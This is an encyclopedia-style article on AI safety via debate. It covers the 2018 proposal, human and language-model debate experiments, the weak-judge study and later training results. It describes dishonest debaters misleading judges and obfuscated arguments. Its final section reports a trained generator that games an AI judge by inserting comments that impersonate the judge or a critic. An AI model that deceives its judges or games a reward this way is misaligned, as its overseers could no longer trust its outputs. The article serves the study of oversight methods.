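# The 2024 weak-judge debate study by Jannis Bulian and colleagues: its place in AI debate research and its reception

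## The 2018 debate proposal and the experiments with human debaters

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether a weaker language model answers questions more accurately after reading a debate between two stronger ones. The paper has eleven authors, all at Google DeepMind. Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel are equal first authors. Jannis Bulian, who works on evaluating language models and wrote a doctoral thesis in complexity theory, is sixth. On 8 July 2024, zac_kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) announced the paper under the same title on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post's byline has seven names and omits Bulian and three co-authors. The version that Kenton and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, lists all eleven.

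Bulian appears to have made no public statement of his own on debate, so the views in the study are the team's. The closest is a remark in an earlier paper he co-wrote. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) gave human raters a GPT-4 critique of each answer they graded, and likened this to a debate with a single turn. On 30 answers with known flaws, a majority of three raters caught 77% of the flaws with the critique and 60% without it. The paper has eleven authors, listed in random order, so this remark is not Bulian's alone either.

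Both papers address a problem in supervising AI. Developers train language models partly through human feedback. People compare or score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, the same training may teach a model merely to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems accurately on tasks they cannot easily check. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Experimenters often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, while the judge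 asks questions.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The debate is mainly a way to train the agents, and after training, users can take the opening answer and skip the rest.

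The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a liar who faces an equally able opponent should lose, and training should push both sides towards honesty. More precisely, Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own), both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They did not prove this for human judges, and said experiments would be needed to determine whether the claim holds in any given setting.

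The 2018 proposal illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line of argument until it reaches a point that the judge can settle, so the judge never sees a full list of either place's merits. An agent who abandons that line, as Alice would by switching to Hawaii, concedes.

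To work out which questions debate could, in theory, let a limited judge answer, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a procedure H that answers yes or no in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a candidate solution x for H to check, H can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify but may be hard to find. The answer to a question q is then yes if H(q, x) = 1 for some x. If an opponent can reply with any y, the first agent needs an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. This condition defines a higher class, Σ₂P, which is where Bulian and colleagues placed their one-critique protocol. Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's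 length, optimal debate in front of the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

One of the paper's illustrations is counting primes, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then divide her total between the two halves of the range, and because the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. She claims four primes below 8, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is wrong. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice divides it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second group. She then claims one prime at 12 or 13 and another at 14 or 15. Bob challenges the last pair, so Alice has to name a number, and she says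 15. The judge, who until now has only had to add, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Four halvings were enough for sixteen numbers, and a hundred would be enough for 2¹⁰⁰. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false half to attack. The procedure reduces only the judge's work. Bob still has to know which half is wrong, and finding out may take an enormous computation when the range is very large.

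The guarantee applies to debaters at optimal play, with unlimited computing power in the proof, and not to just any two models asked to argue. Irving and colleagues offered the complexity classes only as analogies. They hoped to approach optimal play through self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, as AlphaZero had done at Go, but they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge there. They could imagine training going in circles, with both agents becoming honest and forgetting how to expose lies because neither tells any, until one goes back to lying and wins for a while. They also worried that a judge might refuse to give up a false belief whatever the honest side said. Kenton and colleagues restated the main condition in 2024, writing that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's verdicts has converged.

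Another gap in the 2018 analysis was that the honest debater might need exponentially many steps of computation to defend the truth. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols for problems that very extensive human checking could settle. In these protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the verifier consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the argument runs.

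### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They first trained an image classifier, the judge, to recognise a digit from six of its nonzero pixels picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time, and a version that saw only four pixels was right 48.2% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to this judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the debater arguing for the false digit could choose misleading ones.

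When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The scoring favoured the liar, who got credit for whichever of the nine possible false digits worked best. When the liar could change its story during the game, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Committing to a claim matters here for the same reason as in the prime-counting game, where Alice loses because she cannot take back her earlier totals.

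The debaters in this test chose each move by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge's responses, and did not learn anything. Their play was therefore fairly close to the optimal play that the theory calls for, but the game had no human judge and gave debaters no way to forge evidence. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with a photograph of a cat or a dog, in which each debater could reveal a single pixel. Based on informal play, they reported that lying was extremely difficult, and they left formal tests for later.

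### People as debaters

Researchers who wanted debates in natural language had to recruit people. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran human debates on counterintuitive physics questions and found a problem, which Michael and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. A dishonest debater can make a long argument with many parts that both sides know contains an error, though neither can say where. The judge then has trouble telling this argument from a sound one of similar length. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on related protocols, names these obfuscated arguments as an example of the limitations that more recent work on debate has focused on.

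A group based mainly at New York University chose reading comprehension instead, because the right answer is known and the difficulty is easy to control. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers with access to the full text argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters with up to three short excerpts. The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story. They answered more accurately when given the excerpts, but adding the arguments did not help. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong option passed both of the team's tests for a good decoy, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts added, and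 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments.

These debates may have failed because neither argument answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They paid writers to rebut the existing arguments and gave 16 of their best judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw only the story and the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the team raised the penalty for wrong answers, error rates were almost the same with arguments (13.3%) and without them (13.7%). None of these differences was statistically significant.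 Adding rebuttals therefore did not make debate helpful, at least for judges who could skim the story themselves.

Michael and colleagues suspected that the skimming was part of the problem, so they didn't let the judge read the story. In their hidden-passage task, the debaters had the full text, and the judge saw only what they wrote and up to 250 characters per turn of quotations verified by software. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop, so a debater could never be sure of having the last word. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six belonged to the research team. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single person argued for one answer and had twice the space. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the adviser is knowingly wrong half the time.

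Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The team estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some of the questions were ambiguous or mistaken. Debates were shorter than consultancies and revealed on average only 3.5% of the story. Dishonest advisers in consultancy fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the judges' mistakes in consultancy, the adviser had kept the decisive passage from the judge, which is harder to do with an opponent present. In debate, by contrast, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of the mistakes, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply.

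This is the best evidence for debate from human debaters, but it isn't overwhelming. The difference in accuracy has a p-value of 0.04, just within the usual threshold for significance. The team also did not run the conditions side by side, since it began collecting data in February 2023 and developed consultancy only in June.

Debate also did better than consultancy when judges were scored on their confidence. Each judge reported a probability for each answer and scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right one, minus 0.05 for every extra round requested. Human debate averaged −0.89 and human consultancy −1.24, so judges in consultancy did worse on average than if they had reported 50% and requested no extra rounds, which would have scored −1. Stated confidence was also closer to actual accuracy in debate, with an average error of 0.11 against 0.17 in consultancy. But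 judges who were at least 95% sure at the end of a debate were right only 88% of the time, a problem for a method meant to catch confident mistakes.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and people still judged. Accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, not a significant difference. As a consultant, GPT-4 led judges to the right answer more often when it argued for the wrong one (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), apparently because it lied so clumsily that judges noticed. It also debated poorly. It engaged less with its opponent's points than people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, against 3% for the human debaters. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that better prompts might have improved its performance. Early in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got language models to debate effectively on the same kind of task.

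The human debaters stood in for AI systems that did not yet exist. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of work, argues that if a debate can lift a judge who has not read the story to the level of someone who has, the same protocol might help an expert reach reliable answers beyond the expert's own ability. The comparison with GPT-4 is also encouraging, since replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human debaters raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. But the comparison covers only two levels of skill, and the debaters differed in other ways. GPT-4 had been trained to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues conceded that this may account for some of its weakness as a dishonest consultant.

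Experiments with human debaters cannot show how debate works at equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing strategy. A student who debates for a few months does not search for winning lies as thoroughly as a system trained on the judge's verdicts. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early. The judges' 84% accuracy may therefore be partly due to the dishonest debaters' lack of skill.

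Hiding the passage is a limited test because it gives the debaters more information than the judge, but not greater reasoning ability. Irving and colleagues had recommended this kind of design in 2018 as a substitute for debaters who think better than the judge, because no available system out-thought people on most tasks. Kenton and colleagues expected superhuman AI to surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge, and in six of their nine tasks the judge sees everything that the debaters see.

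## Experiments that prompt language models to debate

Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a better result with a newer version of GPT-4 on the same kind of task, and won a best-paper award at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Five months later, Kenton and colleagues published the weak-judge study, which tested debate on many more tasks. The main experiments in both 2024 papers were inference-only, meaning that the researchers prompted existing models to play the roles and did not train them on the outcome.

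### Debates about hidden stories

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset used in the earlier human debates. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, in at most 150 words a turn. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge never saw the story, and software checked quotations against it. The judge was told to trust only exact matches. A consultant had up to 300 words a turn, so that debate and consultancy transcripts had the same maximum length.

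When GPT-4 Turbo was both debater and judge, the judge was right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 54% after consultancy, 48% with no help and 92.5% when it could read the story. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. These figures come from only 47 questions, but on a larger set of 400, every model judge was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Letting the human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

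Much of the benefit seems to have come from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge did better when it saw only the quotations than when it also read the arguments around them, because free text gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. The judge did worst when it read arguments without quotations. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that excerpts helped human judges but written arguments added nothing.

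Khan and colleagues also used an Elo rating, a skill score computed from wins and losses and best known from chess, to measure how persuasive a debater is. The rating depends only on the judge's verdicts, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answers. They rated 20 debaters built from four language models. Some debaters used best-of-N, which means drawing N candidate arguments and submitting the one that another model rates most persuasive. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself, and the judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher rating, which is the finding the paper's title refers to. Extra skill evidently helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

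By contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggested that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improves their arguments for wrong answers.

In the main comparison, however, the GPT-4 Turbo judge was the same model as the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it had no access to the story. Khan and colleagues also ran limited trials on questions with no hidden text. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate did no better than direct answering in these trials, but the judge was again the same model as the debaters. The trials therefore did not show whether debate helps a judge that is less capable than the debaters but has the same information.

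### Nine tasks and four judges

The weak-judge study used nine existing sets of questions, covering three types of task. It reduced each question to two possible answers and sampled 128 questions from each set. Running all the conditions took about five million calls to language models.

The three hidden-passage tasks use QuALITY, BoolQ and GPQA. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, such as whether the cystic duct is the same as the bile duct. A model may already know such facts, so hiding the article matters less. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, and the debaters are given an expert's explanation of the right answer.

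Five of the nine tasks are closed, meaning that the judge and debaters see the same material and differ only in ability. GPQA is used again, without the explanation, along with MMLU (school and college subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In GSM8KQA, the options are two short computer programs written to solve a school arithmetic problem. PrOntoQA tests logic with invented premises, and its wrong option is a correct chain of reasoning with its statements negated. The ninth task, MMMU, consists of college-level questions about images, which the judge can also see.

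Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued every side in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, a small open model and the weakest of the four; GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were about equally strong; and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so on MMMU the judge was always as strong as the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols. In the two direct-answering protocols, the judge had no help from another model and saw the hidden passage in one but not the other. The other four were consultancy, debate, and an open version of each, in which the consultant or one of the two debaters argued for the answer it would itself give. Debates ran for three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. The judge saw their arguments but not the private reasoning that preceded them.

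### Results with assigned sides

Kenton and colleagues tested the difference between two protocols by randomly swapping their results within each question, 10,000 times, and counting how often this produced a gap as large as the observed one. They treated a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

On hidden-passage tasks, judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy or when they answered alone without the passage, except that Gemma 7B did no better after a debate than alone. All four judges, even the weak models, did best when they could read the passage. Debate therefore conveyed some of the missing information to most judges, but less than the passage did.

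Closed tasks are closer to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve, and here the benefit nearly vanished. Debate still beat consultancy. Against direct answering, the result depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B was less accurate after a debate than on its own.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, was less accurate after a debate.

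Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the two middle judges. They thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The results for the two middle judges suggest that debate helps a little or not at all. Even the small benefit is uncertain, because the GPT-3.5 result is one of four comparisons and would not pass a standard Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, which would require a p-value below 0.0125.

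On the image task, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues write that consultancy did significantly worse than the other protocols on this task, but in an appendix they say it is the one task where the p-value for debate against consultancy was not low. Their main claim, that debate beats consultancy on every type of task, is therefore less well supported for images than for text.

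The team suspected that the weak results on closed tasks were partly due to the judges' own training, because developers tune models to answer questions directly and rarely to assess an argument between two other models. If so, some light training in judging debates might help. Giving judges six worked examples in the prompt brought no significant improvement, and asking them to reason in writing before deciding either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Another possible cause is that judges tended to favour an answer because of its position in the list, and did so more in debate than in other protocols.

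The choice of wrong answers may matter too. Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong option, whereas Kenton and colleagues picked one at random for most multiple-choice sets. A random option is often easier to rule out, which would raise the judge's unaided score and leave less room for debate to improve it.

### Why assigned consultancy is a weak baseline

Debate's most consistent success was against consultancy, and Kenton and colleagues themselves called consultancy a weak baseline. Some arithmetic shows why. Take a judge who accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong (the 90% is only an illustration). If the consultant gets the right answer to defend on half the questions and the wrong one on the other half, the judge's accuracy is

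0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

The judge does no better than a coin toss, and would do no better with any other rate of acceptance. Now let the same consultant choose its own answer, and suppose that it chooses correctly 88% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on the hidden-passage tasks. The accuracy becomes

0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.804.

The judge has learned nothing and is no more discerning, yet accuracy has risen by 30 percentage points because the consultant is usually right.

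If the judge accepts right answers at a rate *a* and wrong answers at a rate *b*, accuracy in assigned consultancy is 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2, so it depends only on the difference between the two rates. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 54% after consultancy, which means it accepted right answers 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Their human judges scored 78%, which implies a gap of 56 points.

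Assigned consultancy is useful for measuring whether a judge can tell a good case from a bad one when hearing only one side. But it is a poor guide to how accurate people would be with a single AI adviser that usually gives its honest best answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the ordinary situation, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as having the structure of consultancy. The model in that situation normally picks the answer itself, however, so open consultancy is the closer comparison.

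Two details of the weak-judge study's set-up may also have favoured debate. First, consultants and debaters had the same limit of 150 words a turn, so over three rounds a judge could read up to 900 words from two debaters but only 450 from a consultant. Khan and colleagues had evened out this difference. Length may not have mattered much, since cutting both protocols to a single turn had no significant effect. Second, only the consultant's prompt included the advice that winning mattered more than absolute honesty.

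### When the model chooses its answer

The open protocols address the worry that if a model's own answer is wrong but it can convince the judge, training on the judge's verdicts will reinforce the mistake. Kenton and colleagues took open consultancy from a proposal by Fabien Roger and added open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends its own answer and the other must oppose it.

Bulian and colleagues first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then selected the existing transcripts in which a consultant or debater had been assigned the answer Gemini gave. Gemini's answers were right on 88% of hidden-passage questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions. The consultant in these transcripts was therefore arguing for an answer it would have given anyway, though its prompt still assigned it that answer.

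In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Judges therefore scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong, as would be expected if they mostly deferred to it. In open debate, judges followed the protagonist less often, which made them slightly less accurate when it was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy did not improve. On hidden-passage tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On closed and image tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and Kenton and colleagues add in the NeurIPS version that weaker judges did worse in open debate. This is because Gemini was seldom wrong. When it is right on 88% of questions, a one-point drop in the judge's accuracy on those questions cancels a gain of about seven points on the other 12%. When it is right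 on 71%, a gain of about two and a half points on the rest offsets the same drop. Deferring to an adviser causes more errors as the adviser becomes less reliable, so open debate should then compare better.

The rare wrong answers matter disproportionately for training, because a judge who accepts right and wrong answers alike gives the model no reason to correct its mistakes, even if the judge's average score is high. Kenton and colleagues concluded that open debate is less likely than open consultancy to amplify a model's errors. That is probably the study's best evidence for debate, though it comes from prompted models, and the tradeoff was that judges rejected some right answers.

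Wrong answers are also harder to catch in the open protocols than in assigned consultancy. Judges were less accurate when a consultant argued for a wrong answer it had chosen than for one it had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to question difficulty, because the questions Gemini gets wrong by itself are harder than average, while consultants are assigned wrong answers regardless of difficulty.

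### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Kenton and colleagues then tested whether Khan and colleagues' finding about persuasive debaters held on other tasks. They rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four candidate arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings between them. If debater *i* has rating *Eᵢ* and debater *j* has rating *Eⱼ*, the expected share of debates that *i* wins is

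1 / (1 + 10^((*Eⱼ* − *Eᵢ*)/500)).

Equal ratings give each side a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises that to 1/(1 + 10^(−0.2)), or about 61%. Khan and colleagues divided the rating difference by 400, as in chess, so the same lead means about 64% in their paper, and ratings in the two studies are not directly comparable. The ratings are those that best fit the recorded wins and losses.

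To test whether truth is an advantage, the team also rated each debater separately for defending the right answer and the wrong answer. All five were more persuasive when defending the right answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, this advantage grew with debater skill. In the weak-judge study, it grew slightly on hidden-passage tasks and showed no clear trend on closed tasks.

Judge accuracy followed the same pattern. On hidden-passage tasks, where the judge depends on the debaters for information, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings differed less, and accuracy changed little from one debater to the next. Kenton and colleagues called the overall effect relatively small and concluded that the earlier result may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

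This test was narrower than the one by Khan and colleagues that it followed up, with five debaters instead of 20. The ratings came from opening statements alone, so they don't measure skill at rebuttal, which the 2018 theory relies on to expose a lie. The main judge was also as strong as the best debater, although ratings from the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro looked broadly similar. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models rate text from their own model family more highly.

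### Why some debates failed

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates on closed tasks in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, the logic task. In 11 of these the judge had made a logical error, and in the other the honest debater had argued badly. The losing side had often identified the exact flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge had not used it.

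The 12 failures from TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly. In another two, the dishonest debater led an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and the last depended on a fact that the judge could not check.

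The judge was thus at fault in 14 of the 24 cases and the honest debater in only three. Khan and colleagues had found the reverse with human judges, whose mistakes they most often traced to weak arguments for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. Better debaters might fix that problem, but they would help less when a judge reads a correct objection and still decides wrongly. The sample is small and covers only two tasks, but the logic failures count against an assumption behind debate, that a judge who cannot find an error can recognise it once someone points it out.

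The table compares the two studies.

| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the main experiments | Questions about hidden stories | Three hidden-passage tasks, five closed tasks, one image task |
| Main debater | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Judges | People and language models | Four language models |
| Debate compared with assigned consultancy | More accurate | More accurate, with weaker evidence on images |
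| Debate compared with direct answering | 76% against 48% (GPT-4 Turbo), 88% against 60% (people) | Better on hidden-passage tasks for all but the weakest judge; little or no gain on closed tasks |
| Effect of more persuasive debaters | Clearly more accurate judges | Slightly more accurate judges, mainly on hidden-passage tasks |

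## What inference-only tests leave open, and attempts to train debaters

The 2018 theory's prediction applies to debaters trained to equilibrium, but the weak-judge study was inference-only. Kenton and colleagues therefore treated judge accuracy as a proxy for how useful debate would be as a training signal.

The proxy could be wrong in either direction. A prompted model may defend a wrong answer badly because no one has rewarded it for lying well. If training improved its lies, judges would become less accurate. But a prompted model defending the right answer may miss the objection that would settle the debate, and training might teach it to look for such objections. A high or low score therefore doesn't show whether debate would work after training. Kenton and colleagues wrote that they cared about the safety of the strategies that training would produce, and that their win rates gave little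 evidence about this.

The models' earlier training also complicates the results. Developers had trained the debaters to be honest, which is what debate is meant to achieve, and this may have handicapped the dishonest side, as it may have done with GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Debaters may therefore have done better when defending the right answer because the truth is easier to defend, or only because their training made them worse at arguing for false answers. Kenton and colleagues suggested repeating the experiment with models trained only to be helpful.

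The judges' training may have mattered more than the debaters'. In a 2024 summary of its work, Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that the debaters' arguments seemed quite good, and it attributed the disappointing results mostly to poor judging.

### Two tests that bear on training

The main experiments used best-of-N selection, with Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing among four drafts of each argument. This approximates training, which also favours arguments that win, but takes less compute. Choosing among four drafts instead of using just one seemed to raise the debater's Elo rating but did not substantially improve judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

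The sign is mild partly because the selection was weak. An argument that a model writes once in a hundred drafts will appear in a set of four only about 4% of the time, but training could make it routine. And because Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the drafts, the three weaker judges read arguments that had persuaded a different model.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied much stronger selection in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each of 28 problems in coding, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, the group sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model acted as the judge and scored the results. On the coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest reduced accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Picking the best of ten critiques made no detectable difference compared with taking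 one at random, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. If training works the same way, a fixed critic might be enough, and debate would not need two sides that learn from each other.

In the other test, cutting the number of turns from three to one also had no significant effect. Kenton and colleagues called this another mildly negative sign, but thought trained debaters might learn to use the extra turns to rebut each other.

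Bulian and colleagues called for experiments that train debaters and consultants on the judge's verdicts, in the hope that judge accuracy and debating skill would rise together. They also proposed fine-tuning judges on debates and running studies with human judges. Google DeepMind planned first to train the judges to be better stand-ins for people, and then to fine-tune the debaters.

### The first training experiments

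One earlier project had trained both judge and debaters. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) used versions of Claude 2 on the hidden-passage task from QuALITY. Each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing its opponent's. Radhakrishnan trained the debaters with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, by rewarding the argument the judge preferred and penalising the other equally. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers during this process.

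Training the judge raised its accuracy on 500 held-out questions from 73.1% to 77.7%, comparing earlier and later versions of the judge across the same pool of debaters. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but never saw the arguments, stayed at about 67%. The advantage from reading the arguments grew from about 6 percentage points to about 11, which fits Kenton and colleagues' suspicion that tuned judges would benefit more from debate. The debaters also became more persuasive with training, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy.

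In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed to isolate the effect of training the debaters. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had first fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate studies because the original version gave overconfident probabilities and sided with consultants 72% of the time. They trained the debater, the much smaller Llama 3 8B, on existing debate transcripts and then through self-play.

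During self-play, the debater wrote two alternative speeches at each of its two turns, and the team played out every branch. The reward *r* for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's side. For each pair of speeches, the team calculated how strongly the model should prefer the first:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r₁* − *r₂*))).

If the first speech leads to a confidence of 0.70 and the second to 0.50, the target is about 80%. If the confidences are 0.52 and 0.50, it is about 53%, so near-ties have little influence. The usual version of this method, direct preference optimisation, records only which speech did better. The reward is the confidence itself and does not depend on which answer is correct.

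The debater won 31% of debates against other versions of itself before self-play and 67% afterwards. On 433 hidden-passage questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage comes from. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

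| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant's case, for the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, read separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Reading both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Replies can explain at most the other two, and some of that may come from training the debaters against an opponent. Judges were also as accurate on one-turn debates, which allow no replies, as on two-turn debates. Training did not make the second turn useful, though Kenton and colleagues had hoped it might.

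Training did change the use of evidence. The final debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as the version before self-play, while the final consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the successive debaters almost exactly as the tuned judge did (a correlation of 0.98), but the two judges agreed much less on the consultants (0.51). This suggests that the debaters had learned generally persuasive arguments, while the consultants had learned the quirks of one judge. But every question involved a story hidden from the judge, and prompted debates already helped on such questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about closed tasks.

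### DeepMind's training follow-up

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested debate training on a closed task, competition-style mathematics. Four of the eleven members of the DeepMind team had worked on the weak-judge study, but Bulian was not on the team. The team was concerned with reward hacking, where a model learns to win the judge's approval without doing the task well. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the verdicts.

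In their version of debate, a generator solves a problem and a critic attacks the solution. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The generator's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model trained in both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training and never saw the correct answers.

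Without a critic, the generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's scores kept rising. The generator had learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions before a third of the training was over. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

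(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues admit that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They put more weight on the lasting accuracy. Where no one knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when a model has passed its peak and training should stop.

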